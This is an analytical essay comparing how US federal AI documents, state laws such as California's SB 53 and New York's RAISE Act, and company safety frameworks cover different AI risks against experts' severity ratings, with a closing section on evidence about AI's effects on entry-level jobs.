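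Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, scored every document on each subdomain. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk. A 2 means it mentions the risk briefly, in at most a few sentences, without specific measures. A 3 means it sets out explicit measures with clear procedures, typically in at least a paragraph. From these scores, Hung and colleagues calculated breadth and depth for each subdomain. Breadth is the share of the 684 documents that mention the risk, and depth is the share of those mentioning it that score 3.

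The table puts their results for thirteen subdomains beside the figures from Slattery and colleagues.

| Risk subdomain | Frameworks that name it | Federal documents that mention it (breadth) | Of these, documents with specific measures (depth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security | 34% | 332 (49%) | 73 (22%) |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 251 (37%) | 41 (16%) |
| Loss of privacy | 56% | 184 (27%) | 48 (26%) |
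| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 87 (13%) | 37 (43%) |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 33% | 82 (12%) | 24 (29%) |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% | 64 (9%) | 16 (25%) |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16% | 41 (6%) | 12 (29%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | 38 (6%) | 10 (26%) |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 38 (6%) | 2 (5%) |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 36 (5%) | 7 (19%) |
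| Power centralisation | 41% | 21 (3%) | 1 (5%) |
| Devaluation of human effort | 32% | 16 (2%) | 0 (0%) |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 9 (1%) | 1 (11%) |

Coverage drops most between the frameworks and the documents for economic harms. Power centralisation, where AI concentrates wealth and influence among those who control the best systems, appears in 41% of frameworks but only 3% of federal documents. Only one document sets out specific measures against it. Sixteen documents mention the devaluation of human effort, where AI reproduces creative and skilled work so cheaply that people's abilities lose their worth, but none proposes anything specific.

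Shallow treatment is common in these documents, so the low depth figures need a baseline. The highest figure for any subdomain is 45%, for toxic content, and across all risks, about 30% of mentions come with specific measures. At that rate, we would expect such measures in about five of the 16 documents on devaluation, six of the 21 on power centralisation and eleven of the 38 on environmental harm, but they appear in zero, one and two. The shortfall looks real, although many of the documents probably share wording, which makes the counts less informative. For multi-agent risks, nine documents are too few to judge depth, and the low breadth is more informative.

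The table does not show catastrophic risks crowding out other harms. AI pursuing its own goals, the central worry of the AI safety community, appears in 38 documents, as many as environmental harm and fewer than half as many as discrimination. The most broadly covered risks mostly concern whether systems are secure and work properly. Measures are more common in documents on AI pursuing its own goals than in documents on environmental harm, but only ten documents in the first group contain them, over six years.

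Part of the explanation may be whom the documents address. National security appears in 415 of them and public administration in 392, and these are the only two sectors covered in detail by most of the documents that mention them. By contrast, 36 documents mention management, administrative and support services, a sector with a lot of routine office work, and none describes in detail how to govern AI there. Many federal AI documents concern what the government itself buys, builds or uses. An order about an agency's software, for example, has little reason to deal with pay in the private sector.

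### Does thin coverage mean that nobody governs the harm?

The strongest reason for doubt is that AGORA collects documents that directly address AI and typically excludes laws that apply to AI without being about it. A competition authority doesn't need an AI statute to sue an AI company that abuses its market power. A worker replaced by software can claim unemployment benefit on the same terms as one replaced by a machine. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that low coverage in their study does not demonstrate a failure of regulation. Older law might already deal with some of the harms at the bottom of the table.

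For any particular harm, only checking the general law can settle the matter, but the objection doesn't explain the overall pattern well. If legislators and agencies wrote AI documents mainly to fill gaps in existing law, those documents would be rarest where existing law is strongest. Yet privacy, discrimination and computer security all had plenty of law and regulators before 2020, and they still receive far more attention than power centralisation or the devaluation of human effort. Hung and colleagues similarly observe that risks matching an established regulatory category tend to get wider coverage. Existing law seems to make an AI document more likely, perhaps because it gives the drafters a model to copy.

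The objection is also stronger for some harms than for others. Competition law covers part of power centralisation, although a company that dominates a market simply because its model is the best may not break any rule. General law does less about the devaluation of human effort. Copyright protects particular works, but it does not help a translator whose clients no longer want to pay for translation. No general law forbids a fall in the price of a skill, and most people would probably not want one. Benefits, retraining and taxes can reduce the harm only after it has happened, and the officials who run them are not responsible for preventing it.

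A second weakness is that the collection mixes enacted texts with proposals. Hung and colleagues therefore describe their measure as documentary attention, which is much weaker than legal protection. Some of the 48 documents with measures on privacy may be bills that died in committee. Including proposals makes the well-covered risks look better protected than they are, while the other risks have little coverage even with proposals counted. For devaluation, the model found no documents with specific measures, not even a proposal.

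The study also gives every document equal weight. A presidential order on AI counts as much as a section of a flood-forecasting act that concerns a research fellowship at the National Weather Service and mentions machine learning as a possible topic.

A language model read the documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* explains that the researchers chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. That is a small test for a system that produced more than 16,000 scores for this study alone. MIT AI Risk Initiative researchers, who ran the classification, found that the model tends to overstate coverage when a text uses governance language. They describe the results as indicative, and the initiative is still carrying out a systematic validation.

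The least reliable count is the one for governance failure, which has 107 documents with specific measures, more than any other subdomain. On an earlier dashboard, the *AI Governance Map*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative warned that the model classified this category too poorly to rank it among the best covered. The rubric that Hung and colleagues print does specify that describing ordinary governance structures is not enough, but it is unclear how well that instruction worked, so it is best to ignore the figure.

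For the harms at the bottom of the table, this bias is less of a problem. If the model sees coverage too readily, the true numbers should be even lower. It could still have missed some documents or put them in the wrong category. Inequality and worse jobs, for example, includes the automation of jobs, so a bill about layoffs would probably count there and not under devaluation. Even if we combine the two subdomains and assume no overlap, only 52 documents mention either, and seven set out measures. (The study's appendix also attaches the description of cyberattacks to fraud and the other way round. One of them has 160 mentions and the other 112, and I would not rely on which is which.)

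The MIT researchers also classified about 1,000 AGORA documents from all jurisdictions. AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort and power centralisation are among the five least covered subdomains, as in the federal study. The fifth is environmental harm; in the federal study, it is inequality and worse jobs. But most of the documents are the same federal ones, so this result adds little independent evidence. State, local and foreign law could look quite different.

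### Twenty-one instruments and one scorer

A smaller comparison from 2026 extends beyond the United States. One person scored 21 prominent instruments, including the EU's AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and several company policies, against 29 risks. A score of 0 means no mention, 1 a mention without consequences, 2 specific provisions, and 3 provisions backed by enforcement. The average across all 609 combinations is 0.64. Economic and systemic risks have the lowest average, at 0.30, and alignment and control has the highest, at 1.04.

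The low average is less alarming than it sounds, because it may reflect a sensible division of labour. If 29 laws each dealt fully with a different one of the 29 risks and ignored the rest, every risk would be covered, yet the average score would be only 0.10. A risk that scores badly in every instrument is a better sign of a gap, and the matrix has eleven with almost no coverage anywhere. One is the loss of human capability through reliance on AI, which would include the doctors' lost skill. Another is the lack of "macroprudential" rules for AI, which would protect a whole economy from dangers that build up across many firms.

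These scores deserve only modest trust. Nobody else scored the instruments independently, and the selection favoured those relevant to the most advanced AI, which probably raised the scores for alignment. The published summary also contradicts itself. It gives Anthropic's policy an average of 2.3 in two categories, but states that no company policy scores 3 on any risk, and scores of 2 or lower cannot average 2.3. The matrix agrees with the federal study that economic harms are neglected, but its exact scores support little beyond that.

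### What the law counts as catastrophic

Counting documents shows how often a harm comes up. The wording of individual laws shows how a harm can be very large and still fall outside them. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is a good example because its central definition is so exact. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" has to meet three conditions:

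- **Size.** The model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.
- **Event.** The harm would arise from a single incident.
- **Cause.** The model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

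The size condition is about 20,000 times lower for deaths, and 100 times lower for money, than the "catastrophic" level on the severity scale by Saeri and colleagues. Many mid-severity harms easily meet it but fail the other two conditions.

The 10 million workers who each lose $2,000 a year in pay have a combined loss of twenty times California's threshold. But no single incident causes that loss, wages not yet earned are probably not property, and offering cheap labour is not on the list of causes. The doctors' lost skill does not qualify either, for similar reasons. Missed tumours could kill more than 50 people a year across a country, but the deaths would occur in many hospitals and result from many separate errors.

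Removing the words "single incident" would still leave some of these harms outside the definition. Suppose models from several companies trade shares lawfully, react to one another, and set off a crash that costs investors $50 billion in an afternoon. The crash is plausibly a single incident, and the law counts intangible property, but the definition still excludes it because lawful trading is not theft and no model has escaped anyone's control.

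Fraud is a harder case. The list of causes includes theft by false pretence, so a model that cheated thousands of people without human oversight might qualify. That would depend on whether a court treated the whole campaign as one incident, and the law's definitions do not specify where an incident begins and ends.

There are good reasons for California's narrow definition. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Such deadlines wouldn't work for a profession's gradual loss of skill, which has no specific date. Some critical safety incidents have a much lower threshold, and a loss of control that injures one person is enough. Legislators were evidently willing to cover smaller harms as long as they were discrete events. The law mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report on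 them, which would do little for anyone's wages. The definition becomes a problem only when people treat it as a list of every serious AI harm.

California's definition of "catastrophic risk" may also be slow to change. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but that review does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk".

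New York has adopted nearly the same threshold as California. The state's RAISE Act set its threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026, Hochul signed amendments that bring the act closer to California's law and take effect on January 1, 2027. The amended definition, which the law firm Wiley quotes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion and also requires a single incident. The state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the act and has broad power to make rules under it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Financial regulators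 are used to considering losses that spread through a whole system, but this definition gives the department little reason to do so.

Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out that most other state AI laws focus on bias and discrimination. State legislators have therefore dealt mainly with unfair treatment of particular people and with sudden disasters, neither of which includes a gradual fall in pay across an entire trade.

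The EU's AI Act is broader. Its definition of systemic risk has no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. It includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", as long as the harm can spread widely through the supply chain. On those words alone, falling pay or fading skills could qualify. But the definition covers only risks linked to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. This excludes the doctors' software, which does only one thing, and may exclude harms that many ordinary models cause together.

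The act's code of practice, published in July 2025, narrows the focus further by naming four risks that signatories must always assess for their most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to society as a whole. A company could therefore add job losses or dependence on a few providers, but it would have to identify those risks itself.

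### What AI companies track

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The legislature noted in its findings that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, so the law partly made an existing industry practice mandatory. Unsurprisingly, the companies' own thresholds leave out harms similar to those the law omits.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the most explicit. Under the April 2025 version, the company tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework is meant for "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The financial threshold is more than a hundred times California's. OpenAI also requires a tracked risk to be measurable and "instantaneous or irremediable". A loss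 of pay that builds up over a decade is not instantaneous, and governments could in principle remedy it, so it would fail this test even if the total were large enough. The loss of a profession's skill might pass as irremediable once the last people with the skill had retired, but a warning would be of little use by then.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* based its thresholds on two abilities: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and automating AI research. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers those areas as well as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and, more tentatively, models that might undermine human control.

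Manipulation is the category closest to a harm to society, and the companies disagree about whether to track it. OpenAI included persuasion in the first version of its framework, in 2023, but removed it in April 2025, preferring to handle it through other policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. That category covers only models that somebody could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Its threshold would not apply if millions of people came to share the same mistakes because they all consulted the same honest assistant, since nobody would have manipulated them.

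## Setting experts' severity ratings against coverage

Officials may write little about a harm because it is small, so to find harms that are both serious and neglected, we need to compare the document counts with a measure of how bad each harm could be. Saeri and colleagues had 272 experts rate the severity of the same 24 risk subdomains that Hung and colleagues looked for in federal documents. Power centralisation has a very large gap between severity and coverage, whichever rating we use. Environmental harm can have an equally large gap, but part of that gap is only apparent.

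### How the experts rated the risks

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other participants' anonymous responses. They held three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and before the second and third they showed participants how the others had voted and why. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, although 79% were from Europe or North America. Each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance, and 214 completed all three rounds.

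For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among the five severity levels, according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, told experts to use the level of the most severe one, so a risk that would cause little financial loss but could bring down a democracy counts as severe.

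A risk's mean severity is the average of the five severity levels, weighted by the points experts give each one. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, the experts give 20 points to negligible (level 1), 30 to minor (2), 30 to substantial (3), 15 to severe (4) and 5 to catastrophic (5). Multiplying each level by its share of the points gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which add up to a mean of 2.55, about halfway between minor and substantial.

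The experts also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. They considered AI users and other people affected by AI the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and suppliers of computing power and data the least. They answered all these questions only for risks they said they knew about. In a separate question, all 272 experts could choose from the whole list up to three risks that concerned them most.

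### The most severe risks

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk subdomain | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
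| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, while power centralisation was at 11%, as was inequality and worse jobs. Saeri and colleagues, citing American dam safety guidelines, point out that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks.

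Three of the five risks that stay above 10% are economic or environmental, and the experts seem to think that ordinary measures would reduce these risks relatively little. Mitigation lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than half for competitive dynamics, but by only about two fifths for power centralisation and less than a third for environmental harm (from 17% to 12%). The 17% and the table's 7% for false information both come from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. PPC Land, a trade news site, mislabels some of the study's other results, so both figures need some caution.

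One expert argued that power centralisation resists mitigation because the companies that develop AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits, which reinforces their lead. That is plausible, but the survey didn't specify the mitigations, so one respondent could have imagined breaking up the largest AI companies and another a voluntary code of conduct. The difference between the scenarios is therefore weak evidence about any particular policy.

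### How far to trust the ratings

On these figures, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 is no lower than 21.5%, because that is the chance of the most likely one. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the combined chance would be 85%. The risks are surely not independent, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined estimate, but anyone who quotes the individual percentages should accept at least the 21.5% figure.

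The experts' estimates may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than their colleagues do, and each expert rated the risks of their own field. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting did. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. But they were forecasting much larger disasters, with a threshold of 800 million deaths in one case, so their answers don't show whether the experts' estimates are too high, or by how much.

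It is also unclear what the experts were comparing AI with. Vasco Grilo, in a comment on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post announcing the study, wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of AI alone. If they would barely change, the experts may have been rating cyberattacks or inequality in general rather than what AI adds to them. One of the experts raised a similar worry, using the example of a statistical formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function. Those patients are less likely to get a transplant, and some die waiting. But without the formula they might need an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover, so it isn't obvious how many of the deaths to blame on the formula.

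The order of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, because a general tendency to exaggerate would raise every percentage. But different people rated different risks, which could distort the order. Dangerous capabilities had 120 raters, power centralisation 80 and environmental harm only 34. If environmental specialists are gloomier than weapons specialists, environmental harm will rank too high.

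### The gap between rank and coverage

Power centralisation and weapons and cyberattacks differ by 0.02 in mean severity, which is negligible. Yet 48 federal documents set out specific measures against weapons and cyberattacks, and only one does so against power centralisation. (If Hung and colleagues confused this category with fraud, as their appendix might suggest, the 48 becomes 62.)

We can rank the risks by mean severity and by the number of documents with specific measures, then subtract the severity rank from the document rank. A large positive gap means that experts rate a risk as severe but few documents deal with it in depth. AI welfare has no usable severity rating, so the document ranking covers the other 23 risks. Power centralisation ranks fourth by severity and ties with multi-agent risks for 21st and 22nd place by documents, which gives it a gap of 21.5 − 4 = 17.5.

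The choice of rating matters, so the table repeats the calculation with two others: the chance of catastrophe that remains after mitigation, and the share of experts who named the risk as a top concern. A dash means the risk is outside the top five on that rating and the study's text doesn't state its exact rank.

| Risk subdomain | Documents with specific measures | Gap by mean severity | Gap by catastrophe after mitigation | Gap by top concern |
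|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 1 | 17.5 | 17 | 19.5 |
| Environmental harm | 2 | – | 18 | – |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 7 | – | 14.5 | – |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 12 | – | – | 12.5 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 40 | 8 | 8 | 5.5 |
| False information | 25 | 8 | – | – |
| Competitive dynamics | 41 | 7 | – | – |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 48 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
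| Overreliance and unsafe use | 24 | −6 | – | 6 |

None of the missing gaps can be larger than 17, because the risks concerned rank sixth at best and the lowest document rank is 23. Power centralisation therefore has the largest gap by mean severity and by top concern, and environmental harm has the largest by catastrophe after mitigation. No documents set out specific measures for the devaluation of human effort, so its gap could be as large as 17. The gap for multi-agent risks could be at most 15.5.

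Ranks can make small differences look large. The top five risks are within 0.05 of one another in mean severity, so their order means little. But the result for power centralisation is fairly robust. If its true severity rank were twelfth, its gap would still be 9.5, larger than any other known gap based on mean severity. It would also need roughly 30 more documents with specific measures to reach the middle of the document ranking. Leaving out governance failure, whose document count is unreliable, would change the gaps by one place at most.

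A bigger limitation is that nobody knows how many documents should cover a given risk. One good competition statute might do more to address power centralisation than 48 papers do to address weapons. The gap between severity ratings and coverage shows where to look for missing governance, but it doesn't measure how much is missing.

### Severity or concern

The risks experts most often chose as top concerns differ noticeably from those they rated most severe. Weapons and cyberattacks come first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and pollution of the information ecosystem, which includes the loss of a shared reality, tie at 21.6%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so the experts show some agreement but no consensus.

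The largest change is for overreliance, which ranks 20th by severity but eighth by concern. Federal documents seem to give it too much attention for its severity ranking but too little for its concern ranking, and that shortfall is about as large as the one for weapons and cyberattacks.

Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations. Experts may choose risks that are prominent in the news but outside their own field, or they may care about things the severity scale doesn't capture. The second explanation is quite likely for overreliance, since the scale has no column for lost skill.

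Neither rating is clearly better. Everyone answering the concern question chose from the same list, so a pessimistic group of specialists can't raise its own subject's rating as easily. But the question doesn't define harm, and fashion could influence the answers. Gaps that appear under both ratings, as the one for power centralisation does, are the safest to rely on, and overreliance is best treated as unsettled.

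### Environmental harm as a test case

Environmental harm is a good test of the method because many authorities that never mention AI already deal with it. The method gives it a gap of 18, the largest in its column, but this doesn't mean that nobody governs the harm. A real absence of governance would be alarming because the International Energy Agency projects that the electricity used by data centres will more than double by 2030, according to PPC Land.

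But a data centre is also a building that uses power and water. In the United States, local governments typically decide whether to permit one, environmental agencies issue air permits for its backup generators, and state utility commissions oversee what its neighbours pay for electricity. None of these bodies needs to know whether the computers inside run a language model or store photos. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whatever the computers are used for, so a rule on power-station emissions applies to the electricity AI uses even if it doesn't mention AI.

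The gap is therefore only partly real. A planning board rules on one site and a utility commission on one state's prices, and neither is responsible for limiting the total emissions that AI adds. Much of the damage from making the hardware also occurs in other countries. These problems are serious, but they are mostly familiar problems of climate and trade policy, and an AI regulator would have no obvious advantage in solving them.

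The severity rating may be inflated too. In the scale's environmental column, "catastrophic" begins at devastation across a continent, which data centres are very unlikely to cause by 2030. Some of the 34 experts may have been thinking of the financial column, where the threshold is $100 billion. The instruction to use the highest level reached by any kind of harm would have encouraged this.

Hung and colleagues had a similar problem comparing coverage with how vulnerable different sectors are. They rescaled each vulnerability rating to between 0 and 1, then subtracted the share of documents on a risk that also mention the sector. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, but only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance. With a top rating, the gap would be 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Across all risks, finance had the largest gap of any sector. Yet banks are among the most heavily supervised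 businesses in the country, mostly under laws that the study excludes. The measure is also demanding, because a sector rated most vulnerable has a gap of zero only if every document on the risk mentions it.

For any large gap, we therefore need to ask whether an existing authority could reduce the harm without a rule about AI. Existing authorities could largely do this for environmental harm, but less so for power centralisation, because competition law covers only part of it.

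### Why AI welfare has no score

None of the 684 federal documents mentions AI welfare, which makes it look like an extreme gap. But the calculation also needs a severity rating, and the survey couldn't produce a meaningful one. All ten areas on the scale describe harm to people, their property, their institutions or their surroundings. The advice to adapt the column on human and civil rights didn't solve this. Some experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a view of the risk's importance.

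A better column might not be enough, because the question combines whether AI systems can be harmed at all with how badly they can be harmed. An expert who chooses "negligible" may be sure that software feels nothing, or may believe that it suffers only slightly. Even an expert who was certain that a model has experiences would struggle to use a scale that counts deaths. If a company shuts down a million copies of a model but keeps the file needed to restart them, the number of deaths could be a million, one or none.

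The same problem affects the questions about vulnerability and responsibility. The survey listed seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors, all human, and experts disagreed about whether they were assigning responsibility for harm suffered by AI systems or by people. Saeri and colleagues therefore warn against reading the low scores for AI welfare as a judgement that the issue is unimportant.

Hung and colleagues included AI welfare in their main sector comparison. It had no documents to offset its vulnerability ratings, which made every sector look more neglected, so they also reported the results without it. The rank comparison has to exclude it too, but that isn't evidence about whether someone should be responsible for AI welfare. The scale captures harms to animals about as poorly as harms to AI systems.

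### What the ratings do to "mid-severity"

Experts expect power centralisation to be about as severe as weapons and cyberattacks when neither is catastrophic. They gave power centralisation an 18% chance of catastrophe, which scores 5, and a mean severity of 3.47. Outcomes in the other 82% must therefore average (3.47 − 0.18 × 5) / 0.82, or about 3.1, just above "substantial". The same calculation for weapons and cyberattacks also gives 3.1. So the ratings don't support assigning each risk a single severity, with power centralisation as a mid-severity harm and a weapons attack as a catastrophic one.

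"Mid-severity" is therefore a better description of outcomes than of risks. Power centralisation could leave a few firms with too much control over prices, a mid-severity harm, or it could end in authoritarian lock-in. A single severity label for the whole risk would hide either the nearly one-in-five chance of catastrophe or the outcomes that experts consider more likely.

The financial threshold makes the label even less certain. PPC Land quotes an expert who imagined 200 graphic designers, each earning $50,000, losing a year's work to AI. Their combined loss is $10 million, which is "substantial" on the scale. If two million people lost the same amount, the total would be $100 billion, which is "catastrophic" on the scale. Two million is a little over 1% of the American workforce, and most people would call a loss of that size a recession rather than a catastrophe. Part of the 11% chance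 that remains for inequality and worse jobs after mitigation could therefore consist of outcomes like this.

An expert could also make the opposite mistake, picturing many separate losses of a few thousand dollars without adding them up, and so rate as minor something that costs a country billions. The survey asked how much harm each risk would cause over five years, but not whether that harm would come from one event or from many small losses.

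## Harms to income, work and the distribution of power

AI can do some work more cheaply than people, which benefits buyers. The people who used to do that work may lose income or find that a skill they spent years learning is now worth little, while the companies that own the AI gain money and influence. These harms belong to three risk subdomains that US federal documents barely cover: inequality and worse jobs, the devaluation of human effort, and power centralisation. There is much better evidence on jobs than on devaluation or power.

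### Fewer first jobs

Employers often give beginners the routine work. Suppose an accounting firm hires ten graduates a year to check invoices, and AI allows four to do all the checking. If lower prices bring in enough new clients, the firm may still need ten. Otherwise, it hires six fewer graduates without dismissing anyone. Those six miss out on a salary and the training to become accountants, while the firm's owners, clients or senior staff get the savings. If thousands of firms do the same, incomes become more unequal and many graduates settle for worse jobs than they trained for.

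If this is happening, young people's employment should fall in jobs that AI can do, relative to other jobs, and it should fall most at firms that use AI. Researchers would also have to rule out other causes and find out whether the people who missed a first job went on to earn less.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. This gap was 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers have no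 comparable gap.

Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them or cutting base pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people use Anthropic's model Claude in them. Young people's employment fell where users mostly hand tasks over to the model, but not where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This pattern is probably the best evidence that AI is a cause, since few other explanations would predict it.

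Higher interest rates are one rival explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring, because they made firms cautious about hiring at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that rates don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. Their later figures support this. The gap for young people between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI is 17.9 percentage points, and it is 17.8 after allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

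Education is a more serious problem. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this halves the gap to 9.1 points, with a margin of error that just includes zero. Graduates may have done worse for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may hurt them because it is good at what universities teach. The adjustment would shrink the gap in either case, so it can't show which explanation is right.

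Earlier recessions produced similar gaps. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) made the same comparison for three periods using official American data. By late 2025, young people's employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% relative to older workers and other industries. The equivalent falls were about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession, long before generative AI. Older workers in exposed industries lost jobs in those earlier periods, but this time their employment held up. That fits the idea that AI replaces beginners, but Meng and Chen decline to attribute the fall to AI. Using a second official source, a household survey, they find a gap of between 2% and 12%, depending on the averaging method.

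Danish data allow a closer test because researchers can see which firms use AI. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) follows firms that first reported using AI in 2023 and compares each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, these firms had fallen 11% further behind their own trend than firms without AI had. The whole difference came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, and again from reduced hiring. Employment in AI-exposed occupations was 25% below trend, against 7% in other occupations, while wages did not respond. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the shortfall, and firms that plan to stay small may be more inclined to buy AI. According to Meng and Chen, Humlum and Vestergaard also studied Danish workplaces and found no early-career decline specific to those that adopted AI.

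AI can have a clear effect on the mix of staff without harming anyone. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) analysed 154 million employment records from 41 countries. Junior employees became a smaller share of the workforce at foreign affiliates of companies that adopted AI, but mainly because the affiliates employed more senior people, which does not in itself make graduates worse off.

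People whom firms no longer hire may also find other work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual rise in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Danish central bank governor Signe Krogstrup suggested that workers who might have joined AI-adopting firms had found jobs elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). This is compatible with the payroll findings, because someone who trained as a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed. The size of the harm therefore depends on how good the other jobs are, and none of these studies follows individual applicants into them.

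Findings on pay differ. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 American occupations and found no effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth where people use Claude most. It estimates the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That total falls in the gap between "severe" and "catastrophic" on the severity scale by Saeri and colleagues. However, the estimate comes from a single study by Apollo, an investment company, and both the American payroll study and the Danish one point to fewer jobs at unchanged pay. The effect was also largest among low-paid service workers, whose pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so a return to normal could look like an effect of AI.

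Entry-level hiring in American jobs exposed to AI seems to have weakened, and AI probably explains part of this, but nobody can yet tell how much. It is even less certain that incomes have become more unequal as a result. Job quality is harder still to judge, because these studies rely on headcounts and pay. A clerk who used to write reports and now spends all day correcting a model's drafts would look the same in a payroll record.

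Labour economists have clearly taken on this harm as a research subject. They have data, methods and a rapidly growing literature, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues maintain public indicators that others would miss if they were discontinued. Labour economists' research is weakest on what happens to people who miss out on a first job, and on whether the remaining jobs have become worse.

Regulators are in a weaker position, because much of employment law protects people who already have a job. In the United States, a large employer must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but no notice if it stops replacing people who leave. Federal age discrimination law does not protect workers under 40. Labour ministries often fund apprenticeships and retraining, and they are accountable for how well they run those schemes, but not for how many beginners private firms hire.

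The Federal Reserve's mandate to pursue maximum employment applies to the economy as a whole. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the American payroll sample, so total employment in the sample could rise by about 6% while theirs fell by about 2%. Tax and benefit authorities can top up a low income, but they have no say in whether a firm trains anyone. So although researchers study the loss of first jobs, no regulator is responsible for addressing it.

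### When a skill loses its worth

When AI does a person's work faster or better, it can devalue their skill even if they keep their salary. Devaluation starts with a cheap substitute for skilled work. Buyers pay less for human work or stop buying it, and other people admire the skill less. Practitioners then lose interest and students choose other fields, until few people are left to teach the skill. Falling fees and departures from a field would be evidence of devaluation if AI was the likely cause. Researchers mostly have to study the non-financial losses by asking people how they feel.

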